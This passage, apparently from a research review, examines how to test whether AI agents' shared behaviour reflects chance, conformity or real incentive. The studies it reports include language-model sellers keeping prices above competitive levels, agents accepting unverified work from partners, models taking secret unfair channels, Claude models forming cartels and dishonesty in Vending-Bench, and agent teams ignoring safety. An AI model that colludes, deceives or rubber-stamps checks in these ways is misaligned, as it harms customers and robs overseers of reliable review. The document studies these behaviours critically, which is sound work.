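| 20 | 73% | About 35 |
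| 50 | 92% | 9 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 6 |

The last column assumes 80% power and a 5% threshold. With 100 agents, six runs will probably all have the same winner. Two equally good labels would produce six unanimous runs only 3% of the time, so a researcher who sees this result can reject drift. With eight agents the bias is just as strong, but the favoured label loses four runs in ten, and a researcher with only six runs would almost certainly miss the bias.

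These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that all agents have nearly the same belief. But random messages make some agents more certain than others, and a slight bias hardly affects a speaker that is already certain. Allowing for this multiplies the exponent by about 1 − α. The chances for 8 and 100 agents then fall to about 58% and 98%, and detecting the bias with eight agents takes about 300 runs. The correction is small here but would be large if α were close to 1.

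Such a bias is very hard to detect in single agents, because distinguishing 50.25% from 50% with 80% power takes more than 300,000 first answers. Flint Ashery and colleagues collected at most 10,000 per model for their two-letter test, enough to reliably detect a preference of about 51.4%. In Tanaka's model with α = 0.2, a label with that much support would win more than 99% of the time in a group of 24. Finding no significant preference in single agents is therefore weak evidence that a group's choice is neutral.

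In a large group, therefore, even a trivial bias can lead the test to reject drift. Cat is no more useful than Dog, and a group that always chooses it has no hidden purpose. If a thousand agents repeatedly settled on the same harmful method, the test would show that something favoured the method, but the cause could just as easily be a quirk of wording as the method's usefulness. In a small group, failing to reject drift doesn't rule out a real advantage, because chance can hide it.

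Tanaka's model assumes that any agent can talk to any other and that choices carry no rewards, so behaviour with payoffs needs a different test. Tanaka also does not prove that one label must eventually take over when α is below 1, although one usually does in the simulations.

### Conformity can look like bias

Under random copying, an agent picks an option with probability equal to the share of agents that support it. If 70% of agents support the option, the agent picks it 70% of the time. A conformist agent picks the majority option more often than that. Conformity pushes the group towards agreement even if neither option has an advantage of its own.

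De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this response in nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They showed an agent the current opinions of all the others and asked which it supported. In most cases, its probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed the curve

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the first opinion's share minus the second's, unlike the m in Tanaka's formula. β measures the pull of the majority, and h is the agent's own bias. If β = 2 and h = 0, an agent that sees 70% support for an opinion adopts it 83% of the time. A researcher can therefore distinguish conformity from random copying by showing individual agents different majorities and recording how they respond.

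Conformity can make a group settle on an opinion that goes against its members' bias. In one experiment, 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B chose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. When they started evenly split, they consistently settled on self-identification. When 90% started with biological sex classification, virtually every run settled on that instead. When 70% started with it, some runs settled on each option. With this model, lasting agreement against the bias was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested. One exception was renewable energy versus fossil fuels, where the group always settled on renewable energy.

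Six unanimous runs from the same starting point would therefore let a researcher reject drift, but the researcher could still misidentify what caused the agreement. If the agents are conformist, the runs may agree only because they all began with the same majority. Researchers can test for this by varying the starting majority, just as Vellend and colleagues proposed varying the order in which species arrive.

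Larger groups don't always agree either. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that how strongly agents follow the majority depends on the model and the size of the group, and that each model has a size beyond which agreement does not emerge. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that the limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

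The agents in this experiment saw the choices of the entire group, while Tanaka's agents saw only the last few labels they had received. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between the limit for GPT-4o and Tanaka's groups of 800. The information each agent receives may matter as much as the number of agents.

### Who talks to whom, and what they remember

Real agents usually communicate with only some of the others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the stored responses of four models to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on different networks. For three of the models, groups took longer to agree when each agent had few neighbours, in one case 12 times as long. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the network did not change which word the group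 usually agreed on.

When all GPT-4o agents could interact, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in every larger group. When each agent had only four neighbours, "he" won 71% of the time with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and always with 100,000. Chance can't explain the reversal, because each network's winner became more consistent as the groups grew. A word's advantage can therefore depend on the network as well as on the model. A null model that assumes any agent can interact with any other could predict the wrong winner with near certainty.

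Networks also affect how easily a few agents can impose a convention. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the losing word and measured how many it took to convert the rest. On the most uneven network, the median was 3% of the population when these agents had the most connections, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. If a population suddenly changes its behaviour, a researcher should check whether a few well-connected agents used the new behaviour throughout, because their persistence may be its only advantage.

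Memory can have opposite effects in different networks. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran 432 naming games with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each of which had three neighbours and remembered 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Longer memory made groups settle later in decentralised networks. In networks with tight clusters or central bridges, it made them settle sooner, but often with several conventions still in use. Different local conventions are therefore weak evidence that agents have adapted to different tasks, just as patches of one species in a neutral model need not reflect differences in habitat.

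In the same experiment, agents' choices closely followed a rule that predicts a partner's next move from the moves of recent partners, rather than one that repeats whatever has earned the agent the most points. This resembles copying common behaviour more than copying successful behaviour, but the two are hard to separate in a naming game because common names are also the ones that succeed.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, also affects how quickly agents agree. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), higher temperatures slowed agreement among Llama 3.1 8B agents but sped it up among Phi-3 agents, which accumulated long lists of competing words at low temperatures. A neutral model calibrated on one language model or temperature may therefore not suit another.

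### Text that models feed back to one another

Models can also influence one another without exchanging messages, when one trains on text that another produced. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses this with n-gram models, simple programs that predict the next word from the few words before it. In each generation, a model learns from a body of text and writes new text that replaces some or all of it.

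Even if nobody prefers one word to another, rare words tend to disappear. The chance that a word with frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words is (1 − p)^M. In a batch of 120,000 words, a word that makes up one in 100,000 has a 30% chance of being missing. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about six in a million. If the new batch replaces all the old text, a missing word is lost for good. Riis shows that this process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of genetic drift in which each generation is a random sample of the last. The batch size corresponds to the population size.

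Choosing which text to publish is a form of selection, and its effect depends on how people or programs choose. Riis compares two kinds of rule. If models look several words ahead but publish whatever is typical of existing text, the text gradually loses its longer patterns, until looking ahead no longer helps to predict it. If publication rewards qualities such as correctness or novelty, some longer patterns can survive indefinitely, so selection can preserve variety that drift would destroy.

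Filtering generated text can also reduce its variety. In an illustration based on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis favoured words that the model could continue from without running out of examples. The model could then generate text for longer before falling back on shorter contexts, but the text became more repetitive.

Riis's proofs apply to n-gram models, and he does not claim that modern language models follow the same equations. But the basic sampling problem should remain whenever models learn from a limited amount of one another's output. If successive generations of agents come to share a way of working, it may have spread because it succeeded, or because the alternatives were too rare to survive in the training text. Records of what developers removed between generations would help distinguish these two explanations, since the final text contains only what survived.

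## When AI sellers keep prices high, what is the right comparison?

In the naming game, no name earns the agents more than another, so researchers need a neutral model to find out what chance would do. In a pricing study, if researchers know the sellers' costs and how customers respond to prices, they can calculate what the sellers would charge without coordinating and use that as the benchmark. This makes pricing an unusually clear test case for harmful coordination, but a price above the benchmark can have causes other than collusion, and researchers can pick the wrong benchmark.

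### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Suppose two sellers offer similar drinks that cost them $1 each. In each round, a seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 13 − 2p + q drinks. A seller loses customers when it raises its price and gains some when its rival does.

The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the one at which neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. Here it is $5. Each seller sells eight drinks and earns $32, and a seller that moved to $4.50 or $5.50 would earn $31.50. The joint-monopoly price is what a single owner of both stands would charge. Here it is $7, and each stand sells six drinks and earns $36.

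Economists combine the two benchmarks in an index:

(profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. If both sellers charge $6, each earns $35 and the index is (35 − 32) / (36 − 32), or 0.75. The price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, but the sellers get three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn.

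The competitive price in this example is five times the cost, so a large margin isn't a sign of collusion. Matching prices, such as those in Anthropic's market experiment, aren't a sign of it either.

### Why sellers might not undercut each other

When both sellers charge $7, each earns $36. If one cuts its price to $5 while the other stays at $7, the one that cuts its price earns $40 and the other earns $24. The usual explanation for why high prices last despite this incentive is that the rival would retaliate.

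Suppose that after any cut, both sellers charge $5 forever. Cheating then gains $4 once and loses $4 in every later round. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next round. Cheating doesn't pay if δ is at least

(40 − 36) / (40 − 32) = 0.5

For a target price of $6, the threshold is only 0.25, because a seller gains less by undercutting. If the rival notices a price cut only half the time, the threshold for $7 rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Sellers can therefore keep prices high only if they are patient and can see what their rivals charge.

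Some economists do not require such a strategy to call an outcome collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) defines algorithmic collusion broadly as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to do so. Customers pay too much whatever the cause, but anyone who wants to lower the price, or to know what the agents would do elsewhere, needs to know what keeps it high.

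### High prices without retaliation

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the best-known early demonstration that programs can learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries others.

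Critics objected that such programs might simply have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. In the example, this could happen in two ways. One is that a seller explores too little. It usually earns $36 at a price of $7, tries $5 once when its rival is also charging $5, earns $32, and never tries $5 again. It therefore never learns that $5 would earn $40 against a rival at $7.

In the other case, the two sellers' prices tend to move together as they learn. Suppose each seller tracks only its own average profit at $5 and at $7, and their prices match with probability s. Charging $7 then earns 36s + 24(1 − s) on average, and charging $5 earns 32s + 40(1 − s), so the high price looks better whenever s is above 0.8. Either seller could profit by cutting its price, and the other wouldn't punish it, but neither discovers this as long as their prices usually move together.

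Abada and Lambin (2023) argued that poor exploration could explain apparently collusive results. *Collusion by Mistake*, their later paper with a colleague, found that Q-learning programs priced more competitively when they explored more thoroughly. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) described a form of synchronised learning called spontaneous coupling. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) were among those who doubted that firms would use Q-learning, since it needs long and costly training and rivals can easily exploit it.

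A direct test is to force one seller to cut its price for a round and watch the other. When Calvano and colleagues did this, the other seller also cut its price, and then both prices gradually returned to the old level. A seller whose price was high merely because it had failed to explore would not be expected to respond this way.

A seller's response to a rival's price cut needs its own benchmark, because ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does. In the example, a seller that maximizes only this round's profit would charge $5.50 against a rival at $7 and $5 against a rival at $5, so it would respond to a $2 cut with a 50-cent cut. A drop from $7 to $5 is much larger, but it could still come from copying the rival's last price, which would deter undercutting without any intention to punish.

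### Language models as sellers

Language models need no long training in the market, so part of the objection to Q-learning doesn't apply to them. Fish and colleagues instructed two of them to maximise long-term profit. The agents received all past prices and their own sales figures, but not the demand formula, and were not told that their rival was a program. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Instructions that stressed long-term profit a second time led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by charging less.

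To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with reasoning about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. This is good evidence that such reasoning can raise prices, because everything else stayed the same. The agents also tended to set low prices for several rounds after a rival set a low price. But that pattern comes from a regression on ordinary play, where something else could have moved both prices, so it is weaker evidence of punishment than an experiment that forced a rival to cut its price.

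The first version of the study dates from January 2024. Fish and colleagues have since found similar results with GPT-5.2, so the behaviour did not disappear as models improved.

### Varying the sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* whether high prices survive when the sellers differ. Most of their sellers ran on an open-source DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The instructions set δ at 0.95 for patient sellers and at zero for impatient ones, for whom only the current round counted. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

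The benchmarks below come from solving the experiment's demand formula for each number of sellers. The index assumes that every seller charged the average price.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two impatient | $1.47 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0 |
| Two patient | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.91 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.49 |
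| Two, one of which can't see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.36 |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 0.87 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 0.57 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 0.36 |

The first two rows are the most informative. The impatient pairs ran on the same model with the same information as the patient pairs, and they found the competitive price almost exactly. In a separate check, a single seller that had to learn from its own sales came within 1% of the monopoly price. Poor exploration therefore probably doesn't explain the patient sellers' high prices. Lockstep learning also looks unlikely, at least in the one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, because the two patient sellers opened at $5.00 and $1.80.

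However, Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show how the sellers kept prices high. "Discount factor" is a textbook term, and mentioning it may lead a model to draw on lessons about price wars. One patient seller cited the discount factor and the danger of a "ruinous price war" when it explained its price.

#### The benchmark for five sellers

Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. They report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and only 3% with five. But they compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price should fall as sellers are added, because more sellers compete harder. If the demand formula kept the same settings, prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive levels for three, four and five sellers.

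The downward trend from three to five sellers remains, but "breaks up" is too strong. Five sellers kept about a third of the extra profit a cartel could have earned, and probably more, because the figure for five uses the average lowest price in the last round. Their prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds, so they might have fallen further with more time.

The three sellers' average price was exactly the monopoly price of $2.00, which could indicate a perfect cartel. But $2.00 is also a round number, and three copies of one model might settle on it for that reason, which would be a shared-context effect. Repeating the experiment with every cost and price multiplied by a number such as 1.37, so that the monopoly price is no longer round, would help separate the two explanations.

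#### One impatient seller

When Keppo and colleagues replaced one of two patient sellers with an impatient one, the average price fell from $1.80 to $1.62. They take this as evidence that differences in patience disrupt collusion. But $1.62 is close to $1.64, the midpoint between the average price with two patient sellers and the average price with two impatient ones. The swap also lowered the sellers' average patience, which could explain the fall on its own. A fairer comparison would use two sellers with the same moderate level of patience.

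In theory, the price should have fallen further, to $1.47, because one seller was impatient and no threat can deter a seller that ignores the future. In the reported run, the patient seller charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. A seller maximizing only that round's profit would have charged about $1.55 against the patient seller. Most of the impatient seller's increase above $1.47 was thus an ordinary competitive response to a rival's high price, so prices can rise even when only one seller is trying to keep them up.

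#### Different algorithms

Prices fell close to the competitive level when a patient language model faced a Q-learning program. The lowest price was 2% above that level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. The Q-learner that was still learning may also have needed more than 1,000 rounds to adapt. Two language models of different sizes kept prices high, but took more than twice as long to settle as two copies of the larger model.

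### Resuming the same history

Forcing a price cut changes one moment in a market. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a broader version of this idea. It saves the history of a pair of agents once they have begun to collude, then resumes from that point several times, changing one thing each time. Because the agents' past is identical, any difference between the continuations must come from those changes or from randomness in the model's output.

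Cahyono used a different task after trying a pricing game with GPT-6-Luna. New agents in that game did not start out pricing competitively, so he couldn't distinguish lasting collusion from ordinary behaviour. He needed both a calculated benchmark and agents that priced competitively when they had no history of collusion.

In the game he used instead, two agents checked each other's work on computer code. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log, which ran to at least 2,000 characters. Messages could hold only 200, so the only verdict the rules allowed was to reject. But agents earned ten points for each correct verdict, and the work was usually sound, so it paid to accept. Cahyono called an episode collusive if both agents accepted. He saved 15 histories for each of three models and ran 1,325 continuations and controls:

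| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, and agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty for accepting, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

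The percentages are the share of episodes in which both agents accepted. The last row shows that the behaviour began because it was rewarded. The second row shows that it continued after the reward stopped. A researcher who removed the reward and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the reward had nothing to do with how the behaviour started.

Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a new agent. After the reward had stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, while the old one still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. The old agent didn't need a willing partner, so its behaviour looks more like an individual habit than a joint strategy. When the reward continued, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one old member were colluding within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 for pairs of new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek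 pairs always did so, even when both agents were new, so they don't show whether an old member makes a difference. Earlier research found that Q-learning sellers stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the one it trained with.

When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion read the full log and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they were not blindly repeating the habit. Agents with wiped memories never accepted it. Removing the obstacle that made the rule impossible to follow worked better than penalties or replacement.

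These rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono saved only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might also have stopped more easily.

### Collusion as a departure from a normal run

Most tasks have no equivalent of the Nash price. For those tasks, researchers can run the same agents without the suspected cause and use the result as the benchmark.

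*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion among agents that share a goal, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. A subgroup counts as colluding if its choices bring the whole group's score at least a set amount, Δ, below the best possible score. Since the best score is often unknown, they use the score from normal operation instead. If a team normally scores 100 but scores 92 when two members act together, the loss is 8.

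Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel to see whether they would collude without being told to. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. The researchers also found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in their messages to collude but often did not act on the plan, so a researcher who read only the messages would overcount collusion.

Two agents could also lower the score by planning badly or being distracted by the extra messages, so a lower score does not prove collusion either. A comparison with a channel that everyone can read would help to account for this. The messages do not always show whether agents are colluding. In Nakamura and colleagues' example of unprompted collusion, one agent claims a task, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, which could equally be ordinary teamwork.

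In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two games a secret tool that would give them an advantage over the other players. The tool was either a private channel to a partner or a set of hints for the agent and its partner. They told the agents that the tool was unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

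As a control, Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools that every player could use, and the same ten models accepted those 95% to 100% of the time. Their acceptance of the unfair tools could therefore reflect a habit of accepting whatever is on offer rather than a willingness to collude. Only Qwen2.5-72B distinguished between the two, refusing every unfair tool and accepting every fair one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds. Both models often accepted the secret tools when neutral wording replaced the warning about unfairness.

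Comparing results with and without the instruction to maximise survival and points is more relevant to instrumental pressure. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%, so the usefulness of the hints seems to have affected whether these two models accepted them. The eight open-weight models in the test did not change their answers at all, so the same behaviour probably has different causes in different models.

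Zeng and Rudzicz measured the tools' effects by introducing them partway through a series of games and comparing the results with the same stretch of a series without tools. With the tools, partners coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead. This is convincing evidence that the tools worked, although there were only three random seeds. For the hints, it is weaker evidence of a tendency to collude, because in one game they included a rule that partners should not challenge each other, so agents could appear to collude just by following instructions.

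### The cartels that were said to disappear

Another approach is to change the model's training and keep the market the same. The best-known case involves Vending-Bench, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. Claude models have formed cartels there, and Futurism reported one case in which the price of bottled water rose to $3. Anderson writes that Anthropic traced such behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

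Anthropic's own account, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, is narrower. It states that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" in the previous model, Opus 4.7, but does not mention cartels. The card also reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier concerning behaviour in Vending-Bench 2, but in that version each model runs its business alone and has no competitors with which to form a cartel.

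Even when Opus 4.8 had competitors, it joined price fixing. Andon Labs' post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes five Arena runs in which Opus 4.8 never proposed fixing prices but accepted when Claude Fable 5 proposed it. Whether Opus 4.8 looks innocent therefore depends on which models it competes with. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports separate simulations in which Opus 4.8 formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs and Fable 5 in 9 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

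The case supports training as a cause of the misconduct. The behaviour changed while the incentives in the simulation stayed the same, so the situation alone can't explain it. The evidence is stronger for dishonesty, which Anthropic names, than for cartels. The case also doesn't rule out instrumental pressure, because training may have strengthened the behaviour for its usefulness in making money, which would be an example of retention. The case counts mainly against the idea that any capable model would work out the same strategy from the situation alone.

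Even this conclusion is uncertain, because Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. At the highest effort setting it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A model that negotiates badly may form fewer cartels because it is less able to arrange them.

Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation when later models avoid cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol did not collude either, yet it earned more than Opus 5 when each ran a business alone. Capable models can evidently recognise the opportunity to collude and decline it, although Opus 5.5's rivals in those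 games also did not collude. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, giving only one of them the business training, and place each among the same competitors.

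## How can null models test for instrumental pressure among agents?

A test for instrumental pressure has to change only how useful a behaviour is, just as a test of whether business training caused the vending cartels would change only the training. This is harder in a group, where contact, copying and shared tasks also affect how often the behaviour appears. No single null model removes all of these effects, so a researcher needs a series of comparisons that each remove one.

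In an invented case, ten agents work on programming tasks with a limited allowance of computing time, and some of them take time that belongs to another team. Before running anything, the researcher defines what counts as taking it and chooses a statistic, such as the number of agents in a run that do so. Five comparisons can then separate the explanations:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed or randomised | What a difference would show | Ecological fault it risks |
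|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo baseline | Model, tasks, instructions, tools, computation | Whether agents have contact | Being in a group matters, for whatever reason | Icarus effect: agents that reach a group differ from those that don't |
| Agents regrouped across runs | Each agent's record and task, group size | Which run each record belongs to | Agents in one run are more alike than their tasks explain | Narcissus effect: the records already reflect contact |
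| Contact with equal payoffs | Contact, memory, group size | Who starts with the behaviour, which now pays no better than the alternative | Success helps to spread the behaviour | A neutral model with enough freedom to fit anything |
| Behaviour made useless | Goal, contact, permission, effort | Whether the behaviour helps | Usefulness affects how often it occurs | Mistaking habitat for competition: something else changed too |
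| Final goal changed | The behaviour, its usefulness, contact | The goal, drawn at random from a list | The behaviour depends on a particular goal | J. P. Morgan effect: goals that gain nothing dilute the rest |

Making the behaviour useless is the only direct test of instrumental pressure. Changing the goal tests whether the pressure is general, and the other comparisons deal with rival explanations.

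### The solo baseline

The solo baseline should come from the same agents on the same tasks, and the researcher should decide at random which agents have contact. In the July 2026 incident, stuck agents were more likely to make contact, so the agents outside the group were a poor baseline for those inside it.

The null model also has to use as much computation as the group. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls for strong baselines and equal computing budgets before crediting a group with collective intelligence, and the same applies to collective misbehaviour. A group of ten agents has more chances than a single agent to find a forbidden shortcut, so it should be compared with ten agents working separately.

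A baseline from the wrong version of a model could create a false group effect or hide a real one. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* gave the same 76 tasks to successive versions of one model. The share of responses that resembled the classic drives was 25% before reinforcement learning, 46% early in it and 12% at the end.

Across 12 tasks, *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) found that groups of agents came closer to their business goals but followed safety guidelines less well than a single agent using the same model. Instrumental pressure would produce this pattern if breaking the guidelines helped the groups reach those goals.

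*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a more mundane cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, but they could not both catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a manager and eight coders, all copies of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, built the program than when one agent did. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between the team and the single agent was only 3 points for the same model.

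Each coder in the sepsis task built one part of the program, and often nobody checked the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Accounting for these three steps removed 84% of the estimated gap across five models. Apparently no agent took responsibility for safety, which can happen without a shared plan to save money. The 84% figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The link between these steps and the gap was weaker in the news task.

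A solo baseline can change more than contact between agents. In this example, the lone agent does the whole task, while each coder does an eighth of it. A closer baseline would give a lone agent one coder's part and take the other parts from a saved run.

#### How uneven tasks imitate contact

In another invented example, each group of ten agents works on one task, and solo runs show that agents misbehave 10% of the time on average. If every task has that rate and the agents act independently, five or more agents misbehave in 1 group in 612. A researcher would then expect fewer than two such groups among 1,000, and might conclude from finding 13 that agents were influencing one another.

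But suppose half the tasks raise the rate to 19% and the other half lower it to 1%. The average is still 10%, and the agents still have no contact:

| Tasks | Rate per agent | Groups with five or more offenders |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 10% | 1 in 612 |
| Tempting half | 19% | 1 in 38 |
| Other half | 1% | 1 in 41 million |
| Both halves together | 10% on average | 1 in 75 |

Thirteen groups in 1,000 is now the expected number. The variance ratio that Gotelli applied to finches would also be misleading here, since it would be about 1.8 instead of 1.

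Researchers can correct this by estimating the solo rate separately for each task. A few dozen solo runs per task would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 19% versus 1%. Smaller differences take more runs to detect, and ignoring them will still make clusters of offenders look slightly more surprising than they are.

### Regrouping agents at random

When the only logs available are of groups, the researcher can build artificial groups from agents in different runs. Suppose there are 30 runs, each with ten agents, one on each of the same ten tasks. An artificial group takes its agent for the first task from one randomly chosen run, its agent for the second task from another, and so on. If the number of offenders varies more among real groups than among artificial ones, something differs from run to run.

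That could be contact or a shared condition, such as a server failure that blocked the honest route for a whole group. Regrouping agents only with others that worked under the same recorded conditions helps separate the two. But regrouping can't detect an influence that is equally strong everywhere. If contact leads nearly every agent in every run to misbehave, the artificial groups will misbehave as much as the real ones.

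A mistake in the shuffling can also guarantee a positive result. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, studied logs of agents that had used a public wiki as a message board. The test counted pairs of edits that different agents had made to the same page within a short time, then shuffled the agents' names. The first version kept only pairs by different agents before it shuffled. Shuffling then put the same name on both edits in some pairs, which removed those pairs from the count. No shuffled count could exceed the real one, so the test would have found coordination in practically any log.

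Correcting this error reversed the result. Neighbouring edits came from the same agent more often than in the shuffled logs, mainly because agents made several edits in a row. The agents' messages clearly show that they passed answers to one another, so the timing of edits was a poor measure of that cooperation.

A negative check would have exposed the original error. The researcher shuffles the names once, runs the whole test on the result as if it were real data, and repeats this many times. A sound test at the 5% threshold finds coordination in about 5% of these data sets, whereas Murtuza's first version would have found it in virtually all of them.

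### Riedl's tests

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used shuffles within groups to look for coordination in a game where agents succeed by acting differently from one another. Ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and their picks must add up to a hidden target. They cannot see one another's picks or the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

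Suppose the target is 127 and all ten agents halve the remaining range after each answer. They each pick 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150 and 130. They are now stuck, because 12 each is too low and 13 each is too high. To succeed, seven agents must pick 13 and three must pick 12. Agents that all reason alike can solve the game only when the target is divisible by ten.

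Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt also told each agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

#### The statistic

The tests use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. One of Riedl's measures, the practical criterion, is

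S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

Here V is the group's error, the total minus the target, and each X is one agent's pick minus a tenth of the target. The first term measures how well the group's error predicts its error in the next round. The bracket adds up how well each agent's pick predicts that next-round error. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' picks do when counted separately.

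Suppose two agents independently pick 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the group's signal is whether their picks differ. If the signal always stays the same in the next round, its current value predicts its next value perfectly, which provides one bit of information. Neither agent's pick alone helps predict the signal, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents always make the same pick, and the signal is that pick and again stays the same. Each agent's pick alone then predicts the signal perfectly, so perfect agreement gives a negative score, S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

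Riedl also measured synergy in pairs of agents, which is information about the pair's next picks that can be obtained only by combining both current picks. Another measure was how well three agents jointly predict the group's next error.

#### The shuffled nulls

These measures tend to be too high in short games, so a raw score above zero is weak evidence. Riedl compared the scores with those from data shuffled in two ways. The row shuffle swaps picks among agents within each round. It keeps every round's total but destroys lasting roles, such as one agent that always guesses low. The block shuffle cuts the game into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks in the same way for all agents. It preserves what agents did within a block but destroys longer sequences.

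The block shuffle moves all the agents together, so it leaves agreement within a round intact. A score above this null therefore shows that the order of the rounds matters. But agents that react separately to the same feedback could produce such a score by swinging between too high and too low. To account for this, Riedl simulated naive agents that only halve the range and removed the behaviour predicted by the simulation. This is a better null for coordination because it includes the shared feedback but no adjustment to other agents.

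#### Results by prompt

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
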